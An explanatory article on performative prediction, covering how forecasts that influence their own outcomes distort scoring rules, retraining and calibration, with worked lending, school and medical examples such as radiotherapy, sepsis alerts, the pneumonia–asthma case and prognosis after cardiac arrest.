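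In this example, half of a lender's applicants belong to a riskier group. When the lender charges everyone the same interest, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group default. The lender then adopts a model that predicts a default rate of 50% plus d points for the riskier group and 50% minus d points for the safer one, and it sets each group's interest rate based on that prediction. Each point of d raises the riskier group's true default rate by 0.2 points and lowers the safer group's by the same amount.

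| Model | Forecast for the riskier group | Share of the group that defaults | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before its use | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The original model fits the old data perfectly but underestimates the defaults that its use helps to cause. The stable model's forecasts match the default rates that result from using it. The optimal model has the best Brier score of the three, even though it overstates the riskier group's risk by almost seven points and understates the safer group's by the same amount.

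This happens because the expected Brier score has two terms, q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q the true probability. The second term is the penalty for miscalibration. The first measures how uncertain the outcome is, which this lender can change, unlike a forecaster who can't affect the outcome. Its exaggeration adds 0.004 to the second term but lowers the first from 0.188 to 0.179 by driving the two groups' default rates further apart. So although the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, it no longer gives the forecaster a reason to report the true probability.

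### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of improving a score. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, and write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of θ on the data that φ produces. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term falls when the new model predicts the current population better, which is called learning. The bracketed expression is negative when deploying the new model moves the population to a state that is easier to predict, which is called steering.

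Suppose the lender is using the stable model and is considering switching to the optimal one. On current data, the optimal model scores 0.194, worse than the stable model's 0.188. Deploying it would change the data and lower its score to 0.183. All of the improvement comes from steering, so an evaluator with the lender's current records would see only that the optimal model fits them worse.

Evaluators can therefore check stability much more easily than optimality. The lender can check stability by collecting data under the current model, fitting a new one and seeing whether the new one does better, but to check optimality it would have to know how every other model would affect its customers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never give its owner a reason to doubt it.

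### When retraining settles down

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new outcomes, fit the next model to them and deploy that. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the population to the model. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The theorem measures the gap between distributions by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. For a yes-or-no outcome this is just the difference between the two frequencies.
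- γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum as the parameters change. A large γ means that the data determine the best model firmly.
- β measures how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss.

The proof bounds the effect of one round of retraining. If the deployed model moves by a distance δ, the data move by at most εδ. The slope of the loss then changes by at most βεδ, and the best-fitting model moves by at most βεδ/γ. As long as εβ/γ is below 1, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most that factor. In the traffic example, with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.6, so each announcement is 0.6 times as far from 50% as the one before. When R(p) = 1 − p, ε is 1, which violates the condition, and the announcements never settle.

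Retraining may not converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. If they all hold, and the loss changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, then every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. When the population barely reacts, ε is small, so a retrained model will be close to the best one.

The proof is stated in terms of rounds of retraining, and each round has to last long enough to observe the outcomes. If each round multiplies the error by 0.6, ten rounds reduce it to less than 1% of its initial size. Ten rounds take ten days for a navigation service that updates daily, but 50 years for a clinic with a five-year forecast. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for any population that adapts slowly in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. They know of no solution when the data have to come from real deployments.

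### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The convergence theorem doesn't cover the school with its 20% threshold, because two almost identical models can lead to very different decisions about a student near the line. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who may randomise can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however abruptly outcomes respond, provided the forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the features. A forecast of heart disease meets this last condition, because it may change whether the patient falls ill but can't change her past smoking.

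His method starts from algorithms for a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. One keeps a tally of its past errors, giving more weight to cases that resemble the new one. For each candidate forecast, it checks whether similar forecasts have been too low or too high on balance, and it chooses the value at which the errors cancel. If no such value exists, it forecasts 0 or 1. After many rounds, the forecaster has a long list of slightly different rules, and she picks one at random for each new person.

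Since the algorithm works against an opponent, it also works for any population, and the forecaster never needs to know R. The guarantee covers a chosen set of tests. Each test compares forecasts with outcomes, either on average or with extra weight on certain people or forecasts. With ten tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's formula limits the average error to about 0.12 after 10,000 outcomes and 0.012 after a million. An error of 0.012 over the whole population still allows a gap of 12 percentage points within a group that makes up a tenth of it. The algorithm also uses each outcome before making the next forecast, so it suits forecasts of daily traffic far better than forecasts of five-year cancer risk.

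Randomisation solves the school's problem only on average. The school could tell a random two-thirds of the group that their risk is 20.0%, which brings no help, and the rest that it is 20.1%, which does, in effect giving out help by lottery. In the first set 24% drop out and in the second 12%, for an average of 20%, almost exactly as forecast. The forecasts pass any test that treats nearly equal numbers nearly alike, but both are badly wrong when the two sets of students are checked separately.

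Perdomo also shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes, forecasts calibrated in his sense are performatively stable, so his method reaches stability without the condition on ε. But stable forecasts can be almost worthless. His construction has no features, and the probability of the event is

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5

No fixed forecast matches the event's probability, because that probability is always one percentage point away from the forecast. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number just above it is calibrated on average. She can also come as close as she likes to passing every continuous test by moving the two numbers close enough together. But her average squared error is about 0.25, the same as for the worst fixed forecast or for saying 50% about a coin toss. If she always announced 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and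 her error would be 0.01. Always announcing 100% would do equally well.

The forecaster could have made the event almost certain or almost impossible by announcing a different probability. But an observer who saw only her forecasts near 50% and their outcomes would conclude that the event was close to random and that she had described it well.

### An event that follows the announcement

The problem is simplest when the event happens with exactly the probability announced, so that R(p) = p. Imagine a currency so fragile that its chance of collapse is whatever a trusted institute says it is. Every forecast is then perfectly calibrated. If the institute announces 30% for a hundred such currencies, about 30 collapse, and if it announces 90%, about 90 do. The miscalibration term in the Brier score is always zero, so the expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a forecast of 50%, 0.09 at 10%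 or 90%, and 0 at 0% or 100%.

Calibration therefore can't help anyone choose between the forecasts, although the choice determines how many currencies collapse. Their Brier scores differ, but only according to how certain each forecast makes the outcome. An institute that wants the best score should announce 0% or 100%, and both score equally well even though only one saves the currency. Likewise, a forecast that guarantees a patient's death scores as well as one that prevents it.

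Real events rarely follow an announcement so exactly, but a weaker influence can have the same effect. The table compares four responses. In each, a forecast of 50% is calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.25.

| How the event responds | Score if the forecast is 0% | Score at 50% | Score at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence, R(p) = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Self-defeating, R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
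| Self-fulfilling, R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Follows the announcement, R(p) = p | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

A forecast of 50% scores best when the forecast has no influence or is self-defeating. When it is self-fulfilling, as in the third row, 50% scores worst, even though it is the only calibrated forecast. A forecaster who announces 0% is wrong, because the event then happens 20% of the time, but she scores better than an honest colleague who says 50%. Suppose each percentage point added to the forecast adds s points to the true probability. If s is more than 0.5, the best score always comes from announcing 0% or 100%. If s is positive but smaller, a forecaster can still gain by exaggerating, as the lender did with an s of 0.2.

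According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, Oesterheld and co-authors found a similar problem: when people consult an AI system about the future, its forecasts can be perfectly accurate and still score arbitrarily badly. They looked for scoring rules that lead to high-scoring fixed points. That solves the forecaster's problem, but the high-scoring fixed point may still be the one in which the currency collapses.

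Someone therefore has to decide which outcomes are desirable. A designer could choose the forecasts that lead to the fewest dropouts or defaults, rather than the most accurate ones. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes an objection from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. If modellers welcome the influence of their forecasts, their values may shape the models in ways that make the models less credible. If they correct for the influence, they may lose its benefits. He considers neither policy satisfactory. For election forecasts, Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against building voters' reactions into the model, even if this would make it more accurate. They want such forecasts to stay simple enough to audit and free of any attempt to manipulate voters.

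This objection is strongest for self-fulfilling forecasts, where an auditor can't rely on accuracy to detect manipulation. An institute that causes a collapse by announcing a 100% chance of one has a perfect record. To show that the institute did harm, the auditor needs evidence of what would have happened after a different announcement.

### What the theory assumes and what researchers have measured

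The basic theory makes strong assumptions about how people react. It assumes that they respond only to the current model, so deploying the same model always produces the same data. It also assumes that they have finished adapting by the time anyone collects data. Drivers may adapt within hours, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that loan applicants can take years to learn how a bank's model treats them. The basic distribution map also lets people react to the model's exact parameters, which few of them will ever see. Later versions relax each of these assumptions but usually add others.

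Perdomo's result does not need most of the conditions on how strongly or smoothly people react, but it does require that each person's outcome depend only on that person's own features and forecast. A school with a fixed number of counsellors does not meet this requirement, because a high score for one student can leave less help for another. Traffic forecasts do not meet it either, because each driver's journey depends on the forecasts other drivers receive.

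Evidence about real populations is scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. Recording one would require deploying many models and observing the population's response to each, which would be slow, expensive and in some settings unethical. Most experiments instead take an ordinary dataset and add an assumed formula for how people react. Fybish and Susnjak report that researchers have demonstrated many proposed solutions only on theoretical models or synthetic data. Such experiments can show that an algorithm copes with an assumed reaction, but not how strongly borrowers, students or patients respond to forecasts.

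Analysts often can't answer that question from a single deployed model's records either. If a school computes every score by one fixed formula, two students with the same record always get the same score, so analysts can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the record. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the score's effect can be identified in some settings, for example if the forecasts contain some deliberate randomness. Analysts also need the forecasts themselves, so an institution that keeps only features and outcomes lacks necessary evidence.

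Perdomo and three co-authors applied this approach to an early warning system for school dropout used across Wisconsin. If the system works, a student with a high score should get help and then be less likely to drop out than a similar student with a lower score. Forecasts that become less accurate in this way would be a sign of success. Kehrenberg and colleagues list the Wisconsin study among the few that use real data, and note that its dataset is not public.

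Digital platforms have provided a more direct measurement. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change it can cause in its users' data by an action such as altering an algorithm. The paper applies this definition to a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), who found that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display to the second slot's average of 0.0233, an increase of 21%. If a platform gives the top slot to whatever it expects people to click, part of its apparent accuracy comes from the slot. However, the 21% figure measures the effect of position, not the effect of telling anyone a probability.

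The concept of performative power also makes Morgenstern's remark about authority and reach more precise. He noticed that a monopoly forecast has more influence than one of several competing forecasts. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopolist has the most power to steer its users, while two firms with interchangeable services have none. A risk score that every hospital in a country uses could therefore change outcomes more than the same score in a single clinic, and its evaluators would have fewer patients unaffected by it for comparison.

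Fybish and Susnjak offer practitioners a grid for rating a model's influence on its own data, and the consequences of that influence, as low, medium or high. They rate credit scoring high on both scales and earthquake aftershocks low on both, but acknowledge that placing a case on the grid is subjective. They also discuss hurricane forecasts, which can save many lives without changing the storm's path. People's response to a forecast of the path therefore doesn't affect whether it is correct, just as with a diagnosis. But a forecast of the storm's death toll can turn out wrong because people heard it and left in time.

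## Why a forecast can stay accurate while it harms patients

When people flee a hurricane, a forecast of its death toll turns out wrong because they survive. In medicine, a forecast's measured accuracy can improve because doctors act on it and patients die who would otherwise have lived.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give patients with end-stage cancer less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre decides to treat only those likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are worth bearing for them. Its researchers use old records to build a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will be alive in six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops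 treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

As a hypothetical example, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, survival is still 60% in the slow group but only 20% in the fast group. Once the centre follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from the fast group, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%.

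The model produces only two scores, so many pairs of patients are tied, and each tie counts as half a correct pair. The appendix to the paper's 2023 preprint shows that the AUC is then the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of the dead who had the lower one. In a group of 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, 60 of the 100 survivors before the change had slow tumours and 60 of the 100 dead had fast ones, so the AUC was 0.60. After the change, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow tumours (75%) and 80 of the 120 dead had fast ones (67%), so the AUC rose to 0.71.

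| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated, original model | Only slow tumours treated, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast survival, slow / fast | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% | 60% / 20% |
| Actual survival, slow / fast | 60% / 40% | 60% / 20% | 60% / 20% |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The Brier score also improves, even before retraining, when the forecast for the fast group is 20 points too high. Deaths in that group have become more predictable, and this outweighs the penalty for poor calibration.

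Withholding radiotherapy would cause extra deaths, but it would neither raise nor lower the AUC of a diagnostic model that identified fast-growing tumours.

### Harmful and self-fulfilling models

Van Amsterdam and colleagues study policies that treat patients whose predicted probability of an event is above a threshold. The event may be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. They call a model harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. They call the model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.

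This definition of self-fulfilling differs slightly from the usual one. In the radiotherapy example, the forecast of 40% survival for the fast group did not come true, since only 20% survived. The policy instead reinforced the ranking of the two groups. The definition also includes models that change nothing and models whose AUC rises because patients are doing better.

The results assume a single feature with two values, such as slow or fast growth. Before deployment, the hospital treats everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only one group, and the proportion of patients in each group stays the same. Treatment therefore changes for only one group, and any change in the AUC comes from that group.

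The first result, their proposition 5, is that the model is self-fulfilling if treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted event in either group, and is not self-fulfilling if treatment lowers it in both. This is because the hospital always treats the group with the higher forecast. When treatment makes the event more likely, starting it in that group raises the group's event rate, and stopping it in the other group lowers that group's rate. Either change widens the gap between the groups and raises the AUC, whether the model initially ranked patients well or badly.

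Under Proposition 7, a model is harmful when it leads the hospital to withdraw a treatment that was helping a group or start one that hurts it. This condition doesn't depend on the model's accuracy on old data, so a model could pass every external validation with an AUC of 0.95 and still lead to a harmful policy.

Together, the two results imply that if a treatment helps everyone, and a hospital that used to give it to everyone now reserves it for patients with good forecasts, the model is certain to be both harmful and self-fulfilling. Hospitals ration ventilators this way during a pandemic. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also give the example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, but they do not show that it has harmed anyone. When doctors instead treat high-risk patients to prevent a bad event, a treatment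 that works in both groups narrows the gap in outcomes between high-risk and low-risk patients, so the model can't be self-fulfilling in this sense.

The combinations give eight cases in which a change in the AUC indicates harm or benefit.

| Who receives treatment under the model | Who received it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
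| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor forecast | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor forecast | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre is in the first row. Its care for patients with good forecasts did not change, so a higher AUC can only mean that its other patients are doing worse. In the last row, a hospital starts treating high-risk patients. If the treatment works, their risk moves closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls. A rise in the AUC therefore indicates harm in half of these situations and benefit in the other half.

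The table is easy to misapply when its assumptions don't hold. Suppose radiotherapy had been useless for both groups and survival in the fast group had stayed at 40%, but a new drug had raised survival in the slow group from 60% to 70%. The AUC would rise from 0.60 to 0.65, and anyone using the table would wrongly conclude that the model had done harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look for past harm where a hospital deployed a model without a proper evaluation. They don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

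They also ran a numerical experiment, varying the size of the groups, the difference in risk between them and the effect of treatment. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, sometimes with an increase in AUC of more than 0.1. They also appeared when treatment helped one group and hurt the other, a case proposition 5 doesn't cover. The experiment used no patient data, so it shows that ordinary treatment effects can cause the problem, but not how often it happens in hospitals.

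### How retraining hides the harm

Checking calibration would have revealed a change at the radiotherapy centre, because 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived instead of the predicted 40%. Detecting this gap takes about 42 such patients, each followed for six months, by the standard used earlier for sample sizes. By then, about eight of the 42 would have died because they didn't get radiotherapy.

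The centre also can't tell from poor calibration alone what caused it. Survival could have fallen because other hospitals had begun to refer sicker patients, and the usual response to such drift is to retrain the model. If the centre retrains it, the model forecasts 20% survival for the fast group, the centre continues to withhold radiotherapy, and 20% survive. The model is now performatively stable, so the data from its own use give no reason to change it. The new records also can't show that radiotherapy helps patients with fast-growing tumours, because none of them receive it.

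Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a similar sequence for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical example, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies, as do others like her. When the hospital retrains the model on records from 2020 to 2025, the forecast for such patients falls to 0%. Meanwhile, ECMO may have improved enough to save them, but the hospital would have no way of noticing.

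### Alerts that prevent what they predict

The opposite error is to abandon a useful model because it looks wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to infection, will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. If doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone in time, blood pressure may never fall, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

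Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 patients have a forecast of 50% and the other 900 have a forecast of 5%. Without an alert, 50 patients in the first group and 45 in the second have the fall in blood pressure, and the AUC is 0.74. With an alert, doctors treat the first group and only 15 of those patients have the fall, so the alert has spared 35 patients. But the 50% forecast is now more than three times the observed rate of 15%, and the AUC has dropped to 0.58. An evaluator who judged the model by its AUC or by the gap between forecast and observed rates would recommend switching it off.

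*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) points out that the better a model and its treatment work, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. It also cautions that refitting the model may not be the best response. In the sepsis example, a refitted model would give the first group a risk of 15%. If the hospital alerts doctors only above 20%, the alerts for that group stop, treatment comes too late, and the risk returns to 50%.

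Some evidence from practice suggests that alerts can change outcomes. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a study of patients near an alert threshold at one academic hospital, found fewer escalations of care with the alert, but no statistically significant fall in deaths. The intervention combined the model with a new routine for doctors and nurses, so the model alone may not explain the reduction in escalations.

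When an alert's accuracy falls, the hospital needs to know whether doctors acted on it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently doctors follow a model's recommendations. If doctors usually follow them and the predicted events become rarer, the apparent loss of accuracy may be a reason to use the model more widely. If doctors ignore them, something else must explain the loss, such as drift.

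### Models that degrade one another

A hospital with several models faces a further difficulty, because each model's forecasts can alter the records on which the others depend. Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains the three scenarios, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results:

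- **Retraining.** The hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it on the resulting records. After one round, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, which is the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged.
- **A new model after an old one.** The hospital first uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then builds a model that predicts death. The second model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
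- **Two models at once.** The hospital uses both models together. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) gives the retraining figures at a fixed sensitivity of 90%, meaning that each version of the model had to flag 90% of the patients who died. If a model starts with a specificity of 80%, a relative loss of 39% leaves 48.8%. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 200 to 512.

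Vaid and colleagues attribute the losses to successful treatment. When a model flags a very ill patient and doctors treat her successfully, her records link signs of severe illness with a good outcome. After enough such cases, a new model trained on these records no longer associates those signs with danger. The second scenario shows that this can happen even if the new model predicts a different event, because preventing kidney injury can also prevent a death.

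These percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions about how often doctors act on a score and how much their treatment helps, so they don't measure the loss in any real hospital. The wide ranges suggest that these assumptions matter a lot. The mechanism requires only that treatment works and that the records don't show which patients received it because of a forecast. Vaid and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals track whose care a model has influenced, and simulate their plans for updating a model at each site before putting the model into use.

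### Pneumonia and asthma

Treatment can distort a model's data in this way before any model is in use. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, because home treatment would be cheaper and more comfortable. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. They built their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

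The study measured how many patients died among those a model classified as survivors. About 11% of the test group died, but when the models classified about 30% of patients as survivors, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died. When a stricter cut-off selected about 435 patients as survivors, most of the models were wrong about no more than two of them.

However, all of these patients had received hospital care, and the project was meant to identify who could do without it. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, who worked on the same project, acknowledged in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that their method assumed low-risk inpatients would be no more likely to die if treated at home. They planned to check this with data that included outpatients. Cooper and colleagues called for careful validation, preferably in randomised trials.

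One of the methods produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the rule reflected a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana added in a 2017 talk that these patients may also reach care sooner.

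The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one set of pneumonia data, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. On the data described here, their lead was only about 0.02. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. It could have corrected that error, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but it had no way to see what similar errors the networks contained, so it chose logistic regression. That model also associated asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could change its weight for asthma by hand.

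Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate kind of readable model to the same data and again found that asthma appeared to be protective. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, and the team suspected that those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. An ordinary test can't expose such errors, because the test patients received the same care as the patients used to build the model, and those with asthma did die less often.

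Monitoring the AUC would have helped in this case, though too late for some patients. Suppose a hospital had used the forecasts to send patients with asthma home. It would have gone from treating everyone to treating only patients with a poor forecast, as in the third row of the table of eight cases. More patients with asthma would have died despite their low scores, and the AUC would have fallen. But at the radiotherapy centre, the extra deaths occurred among patients with poor forecasts and raised the AUC.

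### When calibration stays the same

Since the AUC is an unreliable sign of harm, an evaluator might prefer to check calibration before and after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in their theorem 10, that a model which passes both checks has made no difference to the outcome in either group. Let μ₀ be the frequency of the event in one group before deployment and μ₁ the frequency afterwards. Being calibrated before deployment means that the group's forecast equals μ₀, and being calibrated afterwards means that the same forecast equals μ₁. The two frequencies must therefore be equal. Their difference is

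μ₁ − μ₀ = (π₁ − π₀) × (risk with treatment − risk without treatment)

where π₀ and π₁ are 1 if the group received treatment before and after deployment, and 0 if it did not. The product is zero only if the group's treatment did not change or treatment has no effect on the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model which stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions.

The mathematics is correct, but this conclusion is too broad, because a treatment can have benefits or harms that the predicted event doesn't capture. Suppose the radiotherapy centre had made the opposite choice and treated only patients with fast-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. Half the patients would also have avoided the side effects of a treatment that had no effect on their survival, which is close to what the centre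 wanted. The pneumonia project had a similar aim. If patients treated at home die no more often than they would have in hospital, the forecasts stay calibrated because the project has succeeded.

The theorem also depends on each score belonging to a single group. Most real models have many inputs and give the same score to very different patients. Suppose everyone with a forecast of 40% survival has been receiving a treatment that helps the robust half and harms the frail half. If the hospital stops the treatment for all of them, survival might fall to 20% among robust patients and rise to 60% among frail ones. Overall, 40% still survive, so the forecast remains calibrated although the change has killed some patients and saved others. These effects can't cancel out if the treatment affects everyone with the same score in the same direction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave models with more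 complex features to future work.

A hospital also can't establish that calibration has stayed exactly the same. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 1,850 people to detect a change in risk from 10% to 12%. A hospital that followed 300 would probably conclude that the model was still well calibrated. If 100,000 people received a 10% forecast, the undetected change would mean 2,000 additional events.

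The theorem requires the same forecasts to match outcomes both before and after deployment. The retrained radiotherapy model does not contradict it, because that model is perfectly calibrated only on data from after a very harmful change. Calibration on those outcomes alone is compatible with harm, benefit or no effect. If the centre had previously treated nobody and then begun to treat the fast group, survival in that group would have risen from 20% to 40%, and a model retrained on the new records would be just as well calibrated as the one retrained after the harm.

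An evaluator who has only the records from after deployment can't tell these histories apart. She needs to know how patients fared under the old policy, or how similar patients fare where doctors don't see the forecasts. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can mislead if other aspects of care changed at the same time, so van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer randomised trials. *Validation is not enough* (2026), a study of how clinical AI systems deteriorate after deployment, acknowledges that forecasts may affect the outcomes later used to assess them, but does not model the effect.

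### Forecasts for planning and informing

Some forecasts are useful without changing anyone's treatment, such as a forecast of how many beds a hospital will need tomorrow. For these, stable calibration is good news. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) used past records to simulate different retraining schedules for such a model. Without retraining, its AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and the daily error in the number of beds rose from 2.73 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the AUC in 2024 was 0.838 and the error was 1.78 beds.

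Retraining worked well here because the forecasts had not altered the records, as they had in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues. In practice, the forecasts would probably have little influence on whether a child needed to be admitted, but they could still affect admissions, for instance if doctors admitted more borderline cases whenever the hospital had prepared extra beds.

The same model can be suitable for planning and unsafe for treatment decisions. In the slides for his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, and patients with asthma do have a lower risk under that care. A doctor deciding whether to send one of them home needs to know the risk without it.

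Forecasts can also help patients understand their situation. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* (2013), a guide to research on prognostic models, lists informing patients as one purpose of a useful model. Balcarcel and colleagues distinguish models that only assess risk, which may not need causal methods, from those that inform treatment. But they warn that a forecast can affect treatment indirectly, especially when the outcome is far off.

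In a consultation, using a forecast to inform a patient is hard to separate from using it to choose her treatment. *Prognostic models predicting clinical outcomes in patients diagnosed with visceral leishmaniasis* (2026), a review of models for a parasitic disease, describes a doctor who uses a trusted risk estimate to counsel a patient and then agrees on treatment with her. If the retrained radiotherapy model gives a patient with a fast-growing tumour a 20% chance of surviving six months, she may reasonably decline further treatment. That figure is accurate for patients who don't receive radiotherapy, but her chance would be 40% if she received it.

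## Predicting recovery after cardiac arrest

Unlike a patient who hears a forecast and declines treatment herself, a patient who has had a cardiac arrest often depends on other people to decide. Doctors have restarted her heart, but her brain has gone without oxygen, and she is in a coma on a ventilator while they try to judge how well she will recover. If they forecast a poor recovery, they and the family may decide to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Her death then matches the forecast in the hospital's records, even if she might have recovered with continued treatment.

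According to the American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025), a guideline on care after cardiac arrest, most deaths from brain injury in these patients occur after life support is withdrawn because of a predicted poor outcome.

Researchers judge such forecasts mainly by their false positive rate, which is the share of patients who receive a poor forecast among those who could recover. Suppose 60 of 200 patients would recover with continued treatment, and a test predicts a poor outcome for 100 patients, including 6 of the 60. The false positive rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, they all die, including the 6 who would have recovered. The records then contain 54 recoveries, none in a patient with a poor forecast, so the false positive rate appears to be 0%.

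A mistaken diagnosis would leave more evidence than a mistaken forecast. If the doctors had diagnosed extensive brain damage, a pathologist could examine the brain after death and find it largely intact. That finding would also cast doubt on the forecast, but it couldn't show whether the patient would have woken up.

### How the forecast fulfils itself

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) sets out four conditions that together make a prediction self-fulfilling. Its main example is Chris, a coma patient whose brain tests point to a poor outcome, meaning death or a lasting disorder of consciousness.

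1. Credibility: someone treats the forecast as reliable. Chris's family may defer to the doctor, and the doctor may rely on the research behind the test. Either may also accept a bleak forecast for fear of what survival could bring.
2. Employment: someone uses the forecast. Telling the family already counts, because they form expectations from it. So does switching off the ventilator.
3. Sensitivity: the thing predicted can respond to that use. Chris needs the ventilator to live, so stopping it affects the outcome. A forecast of a hurricane's path fails this condition.
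4. Realisation: the predicted outcome comes about because of that response. Chris dies because treatment stopped.

Chris's death makes the forecast true whether or not continued treatment would have led to a recovery. To separate the two possibilities, Mertens imagines two more patients with the same forecast, Avery and Blake, who both die after doctors withdraw treatment. Avery would have died anyway, so the forecast changed only how Avery died. Mertens calls this an operative self-fulfilling prophecy. Blake would have survived without severe disability, so the forecast changed the outcome. She calls this a transformative self-fulfilling prophecy.

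The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, applied it only to beliefs that were false at first, as in Blake's case. Mertens also applies it to Avery, whose doctors' forecast was right, because nobody can tell the two cases apart afterwards. Both files contain the same test results, decision and death. To distinguish them, a doctor would have to know what would have happened with continued treatment, and withdrawing it removed the chance to find out. Avery's death is therefore no evidence that the forecast was right.

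With most medical decisions, doctors get some warning if they are wrong. Mertens gives the example of a doctor who has no time to test for an allergy before giving an urgent drug. If the patient is allergic, the doctor soon sees the reaction and can learn from it. After doctors withdraw treatment, they get a warning only in unusual cases, such as when a patient whom everyone expected to die starts breathing without the ventilator.

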